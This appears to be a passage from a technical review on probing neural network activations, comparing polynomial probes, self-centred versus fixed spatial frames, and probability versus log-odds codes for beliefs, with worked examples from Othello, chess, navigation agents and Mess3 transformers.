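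Lee and Kondor then tested the idea on two Pythia models with sentences that declared A, B and C each true or false. Linear probes recovered the three truth values perfectly. They then used polynomials in the three probe scores to predict whether an odd number of the statements were true. At every layer they tried, degree 1 gave an AUROC of 0.42 to 0.48, degree 2 at most 0.68, and degree 3 at least 0.999.

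They conclude that the minimum degree is a property of the task and doesn't depend on the layer. But their design made this conclusion almost inevitable, because they gave the polynomials only the three scores as inputs. If a layer had already computed the answer and stored it along a separate direction, a linear probe on the full activations could have read it. The degree a probe needs therefore depends on which products the network has already computed.

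No polynomial converts log-odds ℓ into probabilities exactly, because a probability stays between 0 and 1 while any polynomial in ℓ that isn't constant eventually grows without limit. A polynomial can still fit very well over a limited range. In the tiger problem, one of degree 5 passes exactly through the beliefs for all seven leads from −3 to 3, but at a lead of 4, where the true belief is 0.999, it gives 1.79. A linear classifier is still exact at every lead.

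### Subject–verb agreement in a language model

Higher-degree probes take a lot of compute to train. A full quadratic probe on Pythia-70m's 512 activations has 131,841 coefficients and took Lee and Kondor 44 minutes to train. On the next larger model, which has 768 activations, training didn't finish within their computing budget.

A smaller option is a rank-1 probe, which multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs and adds an ordinary linear probe: (u·x + a)(v·x + b) + w·x + c. An affine change turns one rank-1 probe into another, so these probes are a stable part of the degree-2 family. They are not a family of their own under the theorem because, like neural networks, they don't form a linear space, and adding two rank-1 probes generally gives a rank-2 probe.

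Lee and Kondor tested these probes on whether a subject and a verb agree in number. If singular is +1 and plural is −1, agreement is the product of the subject's number and the verb's. They trained 30 linear probes to detect grammatical properties of individual words, such as number, tense and part of speech. They applied these to the subject and the verb, then used a second probe to predict agreement from the resulting 60 scores. The subject and verb always came from different sentences, so the second probe couldn't succeed by recognising which words had appeared together.

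| Model | Linear | Full quadratic | Rank-1 quadratic | Gain of rank-1 over linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 | 16.8 points |
| Pythia-160m | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 | 19.0 points |
| Pythia-410m | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 20.0 points |

The numbers are AUROC on pairs that the probes hadn't trained on, and a point is 0.01. The full quadratic probe contains every rank-1 probe as a special case, so its lower scores must come from training. It had 1,830 features and 4,000 training pairs, and its AUROC on the training pairs was at least 0.995, a clear sign of overfitting.

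Although agreement is a product, the linear probes did much better than chance, probably because singular and plural aren't equally common. If most subjects are singular, a singular verb is more likely to agree, and a linear probe can use that.

A harder version of the task flipped the agreement answer for past-tense verbs. Rank-1 probes reached only about 0.80 on this version, while linear probes reached 0.61 to 0.64. The target is a product of three signs, so by the argument above it requires degree 3.

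Lee and Kondor also report that probes on the raw activations did worse, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.72 for one that included products. They conclude that combining the scores of simple probes works better. The comparison doesn't settle the matter, because the raw probe, as they describe it, multiplied each subject activation only by the matching verb activation. It therefore used only a few products in one particular basis, which their own theory gives reason to avoid. The scores also came from probes trained for grammatical number, which Lee and Kondor already knew mattered, and a search for an unknown belief would lack that advantage.

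Polynomial probes can also help when nobody knows the right degree. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (*Beyond Linear Probes*, 2025) trained them to detect harmful prompts from the activations of four language models with up to 30 billion parameters. They started from a linear probe and added one degree at a time, keeping the earlier terms fixed. On some models and categories of harm, accuracy was up to 10% higher than with linear probes. But harmfulness has no known formula, so the gain could come from products that the models don't compute or from the probe being more flexible.

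### Where the affine argument stops

The theorem about identical outputs covers only the final layer, because its proof relies on the linear readout that follows. After an earlier layer, the network applies further nonlinear steps, which could undo a bend or multiply two signs. Two models could therefore store a belief in quite different forms there and still give the same outputs. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that middle layers may have other symmetries, which could justify other families of probes.

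Their experiments suggest that linear maps still capture much of the correspondence between models at earlier layers. They trained probes for five properties, including toxicity and sentiment, three-quarters of the way through Qwen-2.5-7B. They then used unlabeled texts to fit a linear map from Mistral-7B's activations to Qwen's, and applied the probes to the mapped activations. AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.97, compared with 0.79 to 0.98 in Qwen and 0.51 to 0.63 in a network with random weights. The match is far from complete, since the probe for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) fell from 0.974 to 0.669.

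Some of these properties are also easy to detect from vocabulary alone. A classifier that used only words and word pairs reached 0.90 on toxicity and 0.98 on jailbreaks. Sentiment is better evidence of a shared representation, because the transferred probe scored 0.97, compared with 0.83 for the word classifier.

Even at the final layer, an investigator can't use affine stability to choose a probe's target. Linear probes for colour, ownership, probabilities and log-odds all belong to the same stable family. If a final layer stores log-odds, a linear regression that predicts log-odds will succeed and one that predicts probabilities will fall short, and both results will be the same in every affine copy of that layer.

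## What if the network describes the world relative to itself?

An agent can describe a lamp as three metres ahead and one metre to its left, or as standing at a certain point on a floor plan. The first uses a self-centred (egocentric) frame and changes whenever the agent moves or turns, while the second uses a fixed (allocentric) frame and stays the same. People use both, and *Allocentric Perceiver* (2026) notes that the self-centred frame supports immediate movement.

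Ownership and time can also be described in either frame. In Othello, for example, "mine" and "yours" are labels relative to the player, while "black" and "white" are fixed labels.

| What the network describes | Self-centred | Fixed | Conversion to the fixed frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| A landmark | 3 m ahead, 1 m to the left | A point on a floor plan | Rotate by the agent's heading, then add the agent's position |
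| A piece in a game | Mine or yours | Black or white | Swap the labels when the other player is to move |
| A past event | 12 steps ago | At step 40 | Subtract from the current step |

A linear probe can handle the conversion for time. If a network stores the current step and how long ago an event happened, the probe can subtract one from the other to get the step when it happened. Subtraction also works for a change of position without a turn. If the network stores its own position and a landmark's position along fixed axes, the probe can find the offset between them. Turning is harder for a linear probe because it multiplies the offset by functions of the heading.

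### How much a turn costs a linear probe

Suppose the network stores a landmark's offset r in its own frame, as r₁ metres ahead and r₂ metres to the left. Let θ be the agent's heading, measured anticlockwise from the world's x-axis. The offset in the world frame is R(θ)r, where R(θ) is the rotation by θ:

x = r₁ cos θ − r₂ sin θ

y = r₁ sin θ + r₂ cos θ

Assume r has no preferred direction and doesn't depend on the heading, and that the headings are distributed symmetrically about θ = 0. For any given r, the sine terms average to zero, so the average world offset is m·r, where m is the mean of cos θ. This average has the lowest mean squared error of any prediction based only on r, and a linear probe can compute it because it is linear in r. The predictions m·r have m² times the variance of the true offsets, so the best possible R² is m².

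| Range of headings, evenly spread | Mean of cos θ | Best R² |
|---|---|---|
| Within ±30° | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Within ±60° | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Within ±90° | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| All directions | 0 | 0 |

If the headings centre on another direction, the probe can include that average rotation, because rotation by a constant angle is linear. The same formula gives the loss in the opposite case, where the network stores the world offset and the probe's target is self-centred. Othello's sign product is the one-dimensional version, with only two "headings", 0° and 180°.

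A linear probe does no better if the network also stores the heading as cos θ and sin θ. At any heading, landmarks are as likely to lie in one direction as in the opposite one, so x averages zero. The heading is therefore uncorrelated with x, and the best linear probe gives it no weight. To use the heading, a probe must multiply it by r. A degree-2 probe can do this and recovers the world offset exactly. If the network instead stores the angle θ itself, no polynomial probe is exact over a range of headings, because cosine isn't a polynomial.

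Another remedy is to train a separate linear probe for each range of headings. Six probes that each cover 60° would reach an R² of 0.91, and twelve that each cover 30° would reach 0.98. But the investigator supplies the heading by choosing which probe to apply, so these scores would be just as high if the network did not represent its heading.

The assumption that r has no preferred direction often fails, because agents tend to face what they are walking towards. If the goal is always five metres straight ahead, its world offset is (5 cos θ, 5 sin θ), and a linear probe can recover this from the heading alone. A good score for a fixed-frame target may therefore show only that the network stores the agent's heading.

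### Chess and Go

The clearest comparison outside Othello comes from chess. In *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen (2024) trained transformers to predict the next character in written records of chess games, then trained linear probes to classify each square as empty or as holding one of the twelve kinds of piece. A probe trained on all moves with white and black labels classified 86% of squares correctly. A probe trained on only one player's moves classified 99.2% correctly, compared with about 71% for probes on networks with random weights.

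Karvonen concluded that the network represents pieces as "my" and "their" pieces. This is probably right, but the 99.2% alone doesn't show it. On white's moves, "mine" and "white" are the same label, so the high score fits either frame. The evidence for the self-centred frame is that a single probe used for both players scored lower. That probe may also have scored lower because the records put a full stop before white's moves and a space before black's. A stronger test would apply the probe for white's moves to black's moves with the colours swapped, as Nanda did in Othello.

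The gap is smaller than in Othello partly because a chess piece's colour is easier to guess. Pieces never change colour, and each side's pieces start at its own end of the board. A probe with a separate constant for each square can learn that a rook in white's corner is usually white, no matter whose turn it is.

In his follow-up paper, *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), Karvonen used 16 million human games and again trained separate probes for each player's moves. The best probe reached 99.6% accuracy, against 74.7% for the same network with random weights. He also used the probes to delete a piece from the network's activations when the network was about to move it. On a board with that piece removed, 40.5% of the network's moves were legal without the edit and 92.0% were legal with it. The network clearly uses this record of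 the board, though the edits don't compare the two frames either.

Fixed labels have also worked in chess. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026) describes a 12-layer transformer trained on 94 million games and linear probes that classify pieces as white or black. The probes read the board reliably, and using them to delete a piece raised the probability of legal moves on the altered board from 41% to about 89%. This is a useful counterweight to Karvonen, but it's weak evidence that the network stores colours. Deleting a knight mainly requires the directions for "knight" and "occupied", which could be the same in both frames. The probe direction for a coloured piece was also close to the sum of a direction for its type and one for its colour, so an edit could work through the type direction even if the colour direction were wrong. Training probes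 with both sets of labels on the same activations would settle the question.

Nanda points to Haoxing Du's work on Go as another case of the self-centred frame. In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Du and colleagues studied Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, and observed that its network has a concept of its own stones and its opponent's, but not of black or white stones. Here, though, the programmers built the frame into the network's input, which consists of 18 grids. Eight show the current player's stones over the last eight time steps, eight show the opponent's, and two indicate whether black or white is to move. The input is therefore relative to the current time step as well as to the current player.

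The network needs the last two grids to identify its side, because White receives extra points for moving second. The input therefore contains enough to work out each stone's colour, but a linear probe on the input couldn't recover colours across both players' moves, for the same reason as in Othello. Leela Zero shows that a self-centred frame works well for Go, but not that training would have found it.

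### Maps in navigating agents

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks to reach a given point in simulated houses without vision. At each step, the network received the goal's position, its own position and its heading, all relative to where it had started. It reached the goal 95% of the time in houses it had never visited.

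The researchers then trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory, showing the free space near its path. The predicted and true plans overlapped by 32.5% on average for the trained agent and 12.5% for one with random weights. This is evidence that the memory contains a map, but it doesn't show whether the map is self-centred or fixed. Although the plan was in a fixed frame, the decoder was a deep nonlinear network and could have rotated a self-centred map to match.

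Another of their experiments seems to favour a fixed frame, but it is also compatible with a map stored relative to the agent's heading. They copied the agent's final memory into a second agent and sent it over the same route. The second agent's paths were 85% efficient, compared with 62.9% for the first agent's, and the memory was equally useful for the return journey. However, the second agent always started with the first one's final heading, so a map stored relative to that heading would still have had the right orientation. At most, the agent would have needed to shift it.

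Wijmans and colleagues decoded the agent's past positions using a target that mixed the two frames. It gave each past position relative to the current one, but along axes fixed at the start. They also repeated the floor-plan test on agents with a depth camera and found no conclusive evidence of a map. They suggest that vision allowed simpler solutions, which is plausible because an agent that can see the walls has less need to remember them.

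Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, compared the frames directly and found that linear decoders worked better in the fixed one. Their agents searched for food and water and avoided predators on a 96 × 96 grid, using a recurrent network with 512 units. The researchers trained one set of decoders to predict the agent's past and future positions relative to its starting point, and another to predict them relative to the way its body was facing. The first set did better than chance up to 50–100 steps into the past and future, while the second stayed at chance.

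There are two reasons not to read much into the fixed-frame decoders' better scores. First, the researchers had trained the network to report its position relative to the start as well as to survive. When they removed the reporting task, the agents did worse in large arenas and the fixed-frame decoders also fell to chance, so training on the fixed frame had produced the fixed-frame map. Second, if a network stores fixed-frame offsets, then by the derivation above a linear decoder for self-centred offsets should score close to zero when the agent faces all four directions equally often. The self-centred decoder's failure therefore doesn't show that the agents lacked the information.

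The training task can apparently lead a language model to form a fixed map of a grid without such direct instruction. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) compares a model trained on foraging paths with models trained on shortest paths. In the foraging model, a linear probe recovered the coordinates of each location with an R² of about 0.93. The shortest-path models had no clear map of this kind and kept relying on the direction words in their input. One of them represented locations on opposite sides of the grid's central axis almost identically. It seems to lack the information needed to tell the two sides apart, so probing it in a different frame wouldn't help.

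Results for general-purpose language models are harder to interpret. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that linear probes for spatial variables peaked at an R² of 0.37 to 0.40 and concludes that these models encode space only partially, in fragments that depend on the task. That may well be true, but scores like these can't show on their own that a map is incomplete, because a fixed-frame probe would also reach an R² of 0.41 on a complete self-centred map if headings varied within ±90°.

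In behavioural tests, models that take both images and text handle the two frames differently. *4MT-VLM* (2026) found a strong bias towards the self-centred view across 43 such models, on questions that people answered with 91% accuracy. *Allocentric Perceiver* reports that removing the images reduced Qwen2.5VL-7B's performance on self-centred questions by 14.8% and slightly improved it on fixed-frame ones. The model apparently gained nothing from the images when it had to take another viewpoint. These tests measure answers, though, and a model could store a scene well in one frame but fail to convert it into the other.

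### When training favours each frame

A network that describes the world relative to itself can need fewer rules. In Othello, as Nanda points out, black's legal moves become white's if every disc changes colour, so a network that uses "mine" and "yours" needs to learn the rules only once. Karvonen similarly guesses that his chess network reuses one "program" for both players. Relabelling the pieces helps less in chess, because white's pawns move up the board and black's move down, so a single pawn rule would also require turning the board around. Keeping track of colour is therefore of some use to a chess network, which may be why probes trained on white and black labels do better in chess than in Othello.

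The same argument applies to navigation. "If there is a wall ahead, turn" is one rule in a self-centred frame, but a fixed frame needs separate rules for walls to the north, south, east and west. Wijmans and colleagues found a related effect when they trained an agent in a single house with the same coordinates every time. It memorised the shortest paths, succeeding every time in that house and never in a new one. When the coordinates were reset each episode, agents learned to follow walls, which also works in new houses.

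The drawback of a self-centred map is that it needs constant updating. The blind agents moved 25 centimetres or turned 10° at a time. An agent with a self-centred map of 20 landmarks would have to change all 20 offsets after every successful step or turn, and any errors would accumulate. With a fixed map, it would need to change only its own position and heading, which these agents received from a sensor anyway. A fixed frame therefore seems more likely in their memory. But their actions were self-centred (forward, left and right), so the network also had to compute where the goal lay relative to the agent's body. The best frame for a probe may well differ between the memory and the layers that choose the action.

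This extra work falls mainly on recurrent networks, which carry their memory from one step to the next. A transformer can use the whole history at every step to compute a new self-centred description. Othello-GPT, for example, builds a new board at each move, so it never has to swap every "mine" for "yours" on the old one.

Uncertainty gives an agent another reason to use a self-centred frame. An agent that is unsure which way it is facing can still know exactly where a visible landmark is relative to itself. If it considers all headings within ±90° of north equally likely, the average of the landmark's possible world offsets is only 64% as long as the true offset, by the same calculation as for the probe. A probe that read this average perfectly would still score poorly against the landmark's true position, because the error is in the agent's belief.

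## Does a network store probabilities or log-odds?

A network must encode both what a belief is about and how strong it is. It could store the strength as the probability that the tiger is on the left, the log-odds, or some other number that rises with both. A linear regression can fit only one of these exactly.

### Why evidence adds in log-odds

Write L for the log-odds of a hypothesis H, so that L = ln(P(H) ÷ P(not H)). When an agent observes x, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the probability of x if H is true, divided by its probability if H is false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

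L after x = L before x + ln(P(x | H) ÷ P(x | not H))

If further observations are independent given the hypothesis, each one adds its own term to the log-odds. A single linear layer can therefore do the whole update, as *Logical Activation Functions* (2021) points out. The layer's constant supplies the prior log-odds and its weights supply the evidence.

In the tiger problem, each growl on the left adds ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 to L, the log-odds that the tiger is on the left, and each growl on the right subtracts 1.73. Starting from even odds, L = 1.73d, where d is the number of left growls minus the number of right growls. Probabilities are more awkward to update because the amount a growl should add depends on the agent's current belief.

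### What a log-odds code costs a probe

Suppose a network stores L perfectly, and L is spread evenly between −A and A. A linear probe tries to predict the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᴸ). With one stored variable, the best R² is the squared correlation:

R² = Cov(L, p)² ÷ (Var(L) × Var(p))

Here Var(L) = A²/3, Var(p) = ¼ − tanh(A/2)/(2A), and Cov(L, p) is the average of L(p − ½).

| Range of log-odds | Range of beliefs | Best R² |
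|---|---|---|
| ±2 | 0.12 to 0.88 | 0.995 |
| ±5 | 0.007 to 0.993 | 0.95 |
| ±10 | 0.00005 to 0.99995 | 0.88 |
| ±20 | Within 0.000000002 of 0 and 1 | 0.82 |
| No limit | 0 to 1 | 0.75 |

As the range grows, nearly all the beliefs move close to 0 or 1, and the curve approaches a step. A step has a correlation of √3/2 with a straight line, so R² approaches 0.75. R² can fall lower if most of the log-odds are moderate and a few are huge, but a log-odds code still reduces the probe's performance far less than the Othello colours did, which brought it down to chance.

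As in the tiger problem, the score hides large individual errors. With a range of ±10, the best-fitting line gives 0.68 where the true belief is 0.92, and 1.23 at the top of the range.

Because correlation is symmetric, the table also applies when the network stores p and the target is L. If the memory is a single number, fitting both targets to it would give an R² of 1 for the right one and the table's value for the other. At ±2, noise could easily hide the difference.

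### What happens when the hidden state changes

Now suppose that the tiger switches doors with probability 0.1 after each growl. The two steps of the update now favour different coordinates:

| Step | Effect on the probability p | Effect on the log-odds L |
|---|---|---|
| A growl on the left | 0.85p ÷ (0.85p + 0.15(1 − p)) | L + 1.73 |
| The tiger may switch | 0.8p + 0.1 | ln((9eᴸ + 1) ÷ (eᴸ + 9)) |

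The tiger can end up on the left by starting there and staying or by starting on the right and moving. The agent adds the probabilities of these two cases, so the switch is affine in p. In log-odds, the same step involves the logarithm of a sum, so no fixed multiplier reproduces it. For example, a log-odds of 1.73 falls to 1.27, or 73% of its old value, while a log-odds of 5.20 falls to 2.15, or 41%.

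If the tiger always switched, L would simply become −L, which is linear again. Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let w be the vector of logits, T the matrix of transition probabilities, and e the vector that gives the probability of the new observation in each state. The exact update is

w′ = ln(T exp(w)) + ln e

When every state has one successor and no two states have the same successor, T only reorders the entries of w. The logarithm and the exponential then cancel, and w′ = Tw + ln e. A linear recurrent memory, whose next value is a fixed matrix times its last value plus a function of the input, can therefore hold the belief's logits exactly. The theorem extends to any deterministic transitions, but if several states lead to the same state, the input function may also need the last few observations and the time step.

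For transitions that are only nearly deterministic, Zhao and colleagues construct a linear filter that shrinks the old logits slightly before adding new evidence. If irregular jumps have a probability of order ε, the filter's error in identifying the current state scales as ε ln(1/ε), the same rate as the best possible decoder. But the filter doesn't reproduce the exact belief, so a probe for that belief could score poorly on a memory that identifies the state almost as well as Bayes' rule does.

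They also tested these memories in a small game, in which an agent moves around a ring of 12 positions and sees only which of four beacons is strongest. Agents that received the exact logits learned slowly and erratically, while agents that received the same logits after a softmax earned the highest returns. Zhao and colleagues attribute this gap to the raw logits' steady drift towards large negative values, rather than to an advantage of probabilities themselves. Agents that received logits from their approximate filter, which stay bounded, also learned well without a softmax.

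These results show what a linear memory can do, but they are not evidence that training produces logits, because the memories were built by hand from knowledge of the environment.

### Codes in neurons and in softmax layers

Neuroscientists have argued over the same choice. Barlow proposed in 1969 that neurons fire in proportion to probabilities, while many later studies relate firing to the logarithms of probabilities. *A probabilistic population code based on neural samples* (2018) notes that probabilities are convenient to add when neurons represent them directly, and convenient to multiply when neurons represent their logarithms.

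Logarithms arise naturally from noisy spikes. Suppose neuron i fires rᵢ spikes, following a Poisson distribution whose mean fᵢ(s) depends on the stimulus s. Then

ln P(r | s) = Σ rᵢ ln fᵢ(s) − Σ fᵢ(s) − Σ ln(rᵢ!)

The last term doesn't depend on s. If the neurons' preferences cover the range of stimuli evenly, the second term barely depends on s either. This leaves a weighted sum of spike counts, so a linear readout recovers the log-likelihood. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) calls this family of models probabilistic population codes.

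A brain with such a code can combine two cues just by adding up weighted activity, but it needs a nonlinear step to sum over an irrelevant variable. *Inference by Reparameterization in Neural Population Codes* (2016) reports that squaring followed by division does this almost optimally. The moving tiger example also requires a nonlinear step.

Some codes store neither probabilities nor log-odds. *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* (Haefner, Savin and colleagues, 2024) compares population codes with two alternatives. In one of these, the sampling code, neural activity consists of samples from the distribution. A probe applied at a single moment would pick up only one sample, so recovering the probability would require averaging over time.

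The 2018 paper also shows that a single code can be of both kinds. In its model of binary features, firing is proportional to the probability of each feature and linear in the log-probability of the stimulus. The question of whether a network stores probabilities or log-odds must therefore specify which variable they describe.

The same applies to a softmax layer. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) study models that give output y a probability proportional to exp(λ·γ_y), where λ is the vector of activations and γ_y is a vector belonging to that output. They describe each distribution by its primal coordinates, λ, and by its dual coordinates, the average of γ_y under the distribution. With two outputs, whose γ are 1 and 0, λ is the log-odds of the first output and the dual coordinate is that output's probability.

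A straight line between two beliefs passes through different points in each system. Between beliefs of 0.5 and 0.995, the primal midpoint is 0.93 and the dual midpoint is 0.75. The dual midpoint is an ordinary mixture, while the primal midpoint favours outcomes that are plausible under both distributions. When Park and colleagues interpolated between "a black dog" and "a white dog" in an image-text model, the primal midpoint favoured pictures of black-and-white dogs, and the dual midpoint kept both black dogs and white dogs.

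The final-layer activations of a softmax model store the log-probabilities of the outputs by construction. The same isn't guaranteed for hidden states, because they usually aren't among the network's outputs.

### The fractal in probability coordinates

The best-known evidence for probabilities is the fractal that Shai and colleagues recovered by linear regression on a network's activations. Their three-state source, Mess3, stays in the same state with probability 0.9, otherwise moves to one of the other two, and emits the new state's own letter with probability 0.85. After a million training steps, the regression's mean squared error was 0.0004 before the network's final normalisation and 0.0003 after. Together with the shuffling and held-out tests described earlier, these low errors show that the activations contain a nearly exact linear copy of the probabilities.

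The Mess3 result doesn't show that the network works in probabilities, because Mess3 barely distinguishes storing probabilities from storing log-odds. The probability that the next letter is A is 0.114 + 0.659b, where b is the belief in state A. This weighted sum seemed earlier to favour probabilities. But *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) stresses that a softmax needs the logarithm of the sum, which a later layer would have to compute. A network that predicts well must therefore hold the next letter's log-probabilities linearly at the end.

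In Mess3, the log-ratio between any two letters stays within ±1.9, a range in which a logarithm is nearly straight. Across all 27 three-letter sequences, weighted by how often they occur, a linear probe given only the correct output logits would predict the beliefs with an R² of 0.993. Given the logarithms of the beliefs instead, it would reach 0.96. A probe would therefore find a slightly bent fractal in a network that stored only its output logits.

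Shai and colleagues found a better fit than this. The probe on the output logits has a mean squared error of about 0.0012 for each probability, several times theirs. So the network holds more information than its output logits do, but it may not use the rest.

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested this on the same trained network by comparing three ways of finding the belief at the final normalisation. The first was ordinary regression, as used by Shai and colleagues, and the second was ridge regression, which penalises large weights. The third, distributed alignment search, looks for directions along which replacing one input's values with another's changes the output correctly, without trying to decode the belief. To test the two regressions, they shifted the activations towards a new belief and measured how far the network's output was from the correct prediction.

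| Method | Error in decoding the belief | Error after changing the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Ordinary regression produced a near-perfect fractal from directions that have almost no effect on the output. It could do this because, without a penalty, regression can give an enormous weight to a direction along which the activations hardly vary. The weight along each principal direction of the activations is the covariance with the target divided by (variance + λ/n), where λ is the ridge penalty and n is the number of examples. One direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounted for 91.5% of the squared weight. This may well be the direction that normalisation holds constant when it subtracts the mean of the activations. If so, part of the failure comes from rounding error and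 is little evidence of how the network stores beliefs.

The methods that did control the output gave visibly distorted triangles. Their decoding errors of 0.003 to 0.004, summed over the three probabilities, are close to the value of about 0.0035 expected from output logits alone. This suggests that the directions the network uses at this point hold log-probabilities of the next letter, but Emneby and colleagues fitted only probabilities, so they didn't test this.

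Longer training gives a further hint that the network is not converging on exact probabilities. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 networks on Mess3 for ten million steps, and the error in reading out the belief kept falling. In a single run of 100 million steps, the error later rose again and began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network was converging on a representation close to the exact belief but not equal to it. That representation may use log coordinates, or it may be an approximation forced by the network's limited size.

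Shai and colleagues' second source avoids the problem with output scores. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise, and repeats. An observer has to work out where the source is in this cycle, and many of the 36 possible beliefs give the same prediction for the next bit. The beliefs could be decoded linearly from all the layers together, but not from any single layer. Distances between the decoded beliefs matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-bit predictions.

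This is good evidence that the network distinguishes beliefs even when its next prediction doesn't require it to. It's weaker evidence that the network stores those beliefs as probabilities, because a probe on four layers of 64 activations has a lot of freedom to fit 36 points. If the network separates the beliefs cleanly, a linear probe could fit almost any numbers assigned to them. Shai and colleagues also cite a hand-built transformer that solves this task perfectly without a linear belief geometry, so good prediction doesn't require one.

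### How transformers add up evidence

The computation before the final layer might settle the question if the final layer can't. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) analyzes one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3. Attention can combine information from earlier letters in parallel but can't apply Bayes' rule one step at a time. The paper finds that attention starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each earlier letter. If x is the probability of moving to each of the other states, the correction is multiplied by 1 − 3x for each step further into the past. The result is a fractal of the wrong shape, which the next part of the layer turns into the belief geometry.

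Piotrowski and colleagues interpret the corrections as changes in probability. That can only be approximate, because each piece of evidence doesn't add a fixed amount to a probability. One growl on the left raises the probability that the tiger is there from 0.5 to 0.85. If the changes added, two growls would raise it to 0.5 + 0.35 + 0.35 = 1.2, which is more than 1.

The same attention pattern also fits log coordinates. Mess3 treats its three letters symmetrically, so a letter's correction points towards the same corner of the triangle in both probabilities and logarithms. Near an even belief, old evidence fades by a factor of 1 − 3x per step in both. The formula is essentially Zhao and colleagues' approximate filter with different scaling. A source with unequal states and sharper evidence would better distinguish probabilities from log-odds.

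*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence for log coordinates. Its one-layer transformer, trained on another three-state source, relied on a short window of recent observations. The transformer's output weights closely matched the best linear map from that window to the logits, and the match levelled off at about six observations. Each recent observation therefore adds a roughly fixed amount to the log-probability of each next letter. The network is accumulating evidence in log coordinates, though it could do this without holding any belief about the hidden states.

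Results are harder to interpret in more realistic text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) steered a language model at each token using one of eight hidden settings, which moved around a ring. A smaller model trained on the text represented the ideal observer's probabilities with a linear R² of 0.49 and identified the current setting 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer. A control model whose training text had no ring structure still reached an R² of 0.41, so most of the fit doesn't depend on learning how the setting moves. Using probabilities as the target could explain some of the shortfall, but Jerpelea didn't try logarithms.

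*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B, a general language model, for groups of features arranged in a simplex, the many-state version of the triangle. It found 13 candidates and calls the evidence preliminary. This search also assumes probability coordinates, because log-odds have no upper or lower limit and a belief stored that way would not generally form a simplex.

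### Has anyone fitted both targets?

No published study appears to have compared linear regressions for probabilities and log-odds on the same network. In the closest study, *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025), Kalburge and Lengyel tested whether networks that estimate a hidden quantity also represent their uncertainty about it. They divided the possible values into 209 to 300 bins and trained two probes to predict the exact distribution over them, one with a hidden layer and one linear with a softmax. The linear probe could succeed only if the log-probabilities were linear in the activations.

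The networks did three tasks. In the first, they combined two noisy cues about one quantity, and the log-probabilities were linear throughout training. This is weak evidence, because the log-probabilities were already linear in the simulated spikes the network received, for the reason given above. In the second, the network had to estimate the sum of two hidden quantities, which requires summing over all the ways to reach each total. Its code was more linear than a copy of the input but less linear than a true log code, and training did not narrow the gap between the two probes. In the third, recurrent networks tracked a moving quantity, and no log code emerged consistently.

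The log code was cleanest where the task only required adding evidence and weaker where it required mixing, as the theory predicts. But the failures aren't evidence that the networks stored probabilities instead, because Kalburge and Lengyel had no linear probe for probabilities. They also trained the networks to output only a best estimate, which creates less pressure to store a whole distribution than next-token prediction does.

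### When there is no list of hidden states

Both targets assume that the investigator knows which hidden states the belief is about. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) studied sources that have no finite list of hidden states. One of them, the Bloch Walk, emits four kinds of token. A conventional model would need infinitely many hidden states to generate it, but a model based on a single quantum bit can generate it using a belief that is a point in a disc. Another, the Moon process, has no finite conventional or quantum model, but a vector of three numbers is enough to represent the belief.

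As in Shai and colleagues' work, the update multiplies the vector η by a matrix T for the observed token, then rescales the result. But the entries of η and T no longer have to be probabilities and can be negative. They are also partly arbitrary, because for any invertible matrix M, replacing η with ηM and each T with M⁻¹TM, with a matching change to the rescaling, gives exactly the same predictions.

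Riechers and colleagues trained ordinary transformers and recurrent networks to predict the next token. They fitted an affine map from the activations of all layers to the compact vector. The similarities between pairs of decoded vectors matched the true ones with an R² of 0.99 to 1.00. When the target instead came from a conventional model whose hidden state is the last three tokens, R² fell to between 0.36 and 0.56 on these two sources. Networks with random weights fitted the compact vector poorly.

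The conventional model used for comparison is crude, since nobody would expect a network to store its last three tokens as 64 separate states. The comparison also omits nonlinear versions of the compact vector. But an investigator who had started from the conventional model would have found a poor fit and might have concluded that the networks tracked no belief. The list of hidden states is itself a choice of coordinates, and log-odds over hidden states can't be defined for a vector whose entries may be negative.

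## What does a network store when the unknown is a continuous quantity?

The tiger is behind one of two doors, so a single number describes the agent's whole belief. The bias of a coin could be any value from 0 to 1, so a belief about it is a curve with a height at every value. A network can't store infinitely many heights, but in many common problems a few numbers determine the curve. Different sets of numbers can describe the same curve, so a linear probe for one set can fail on a network that stores another.

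### Conjugate families

A family of distributions is conjugate to a kind of observation if a belief that starts in the family stays in it after every update. Bayes' rule then changes only the family's parameters.

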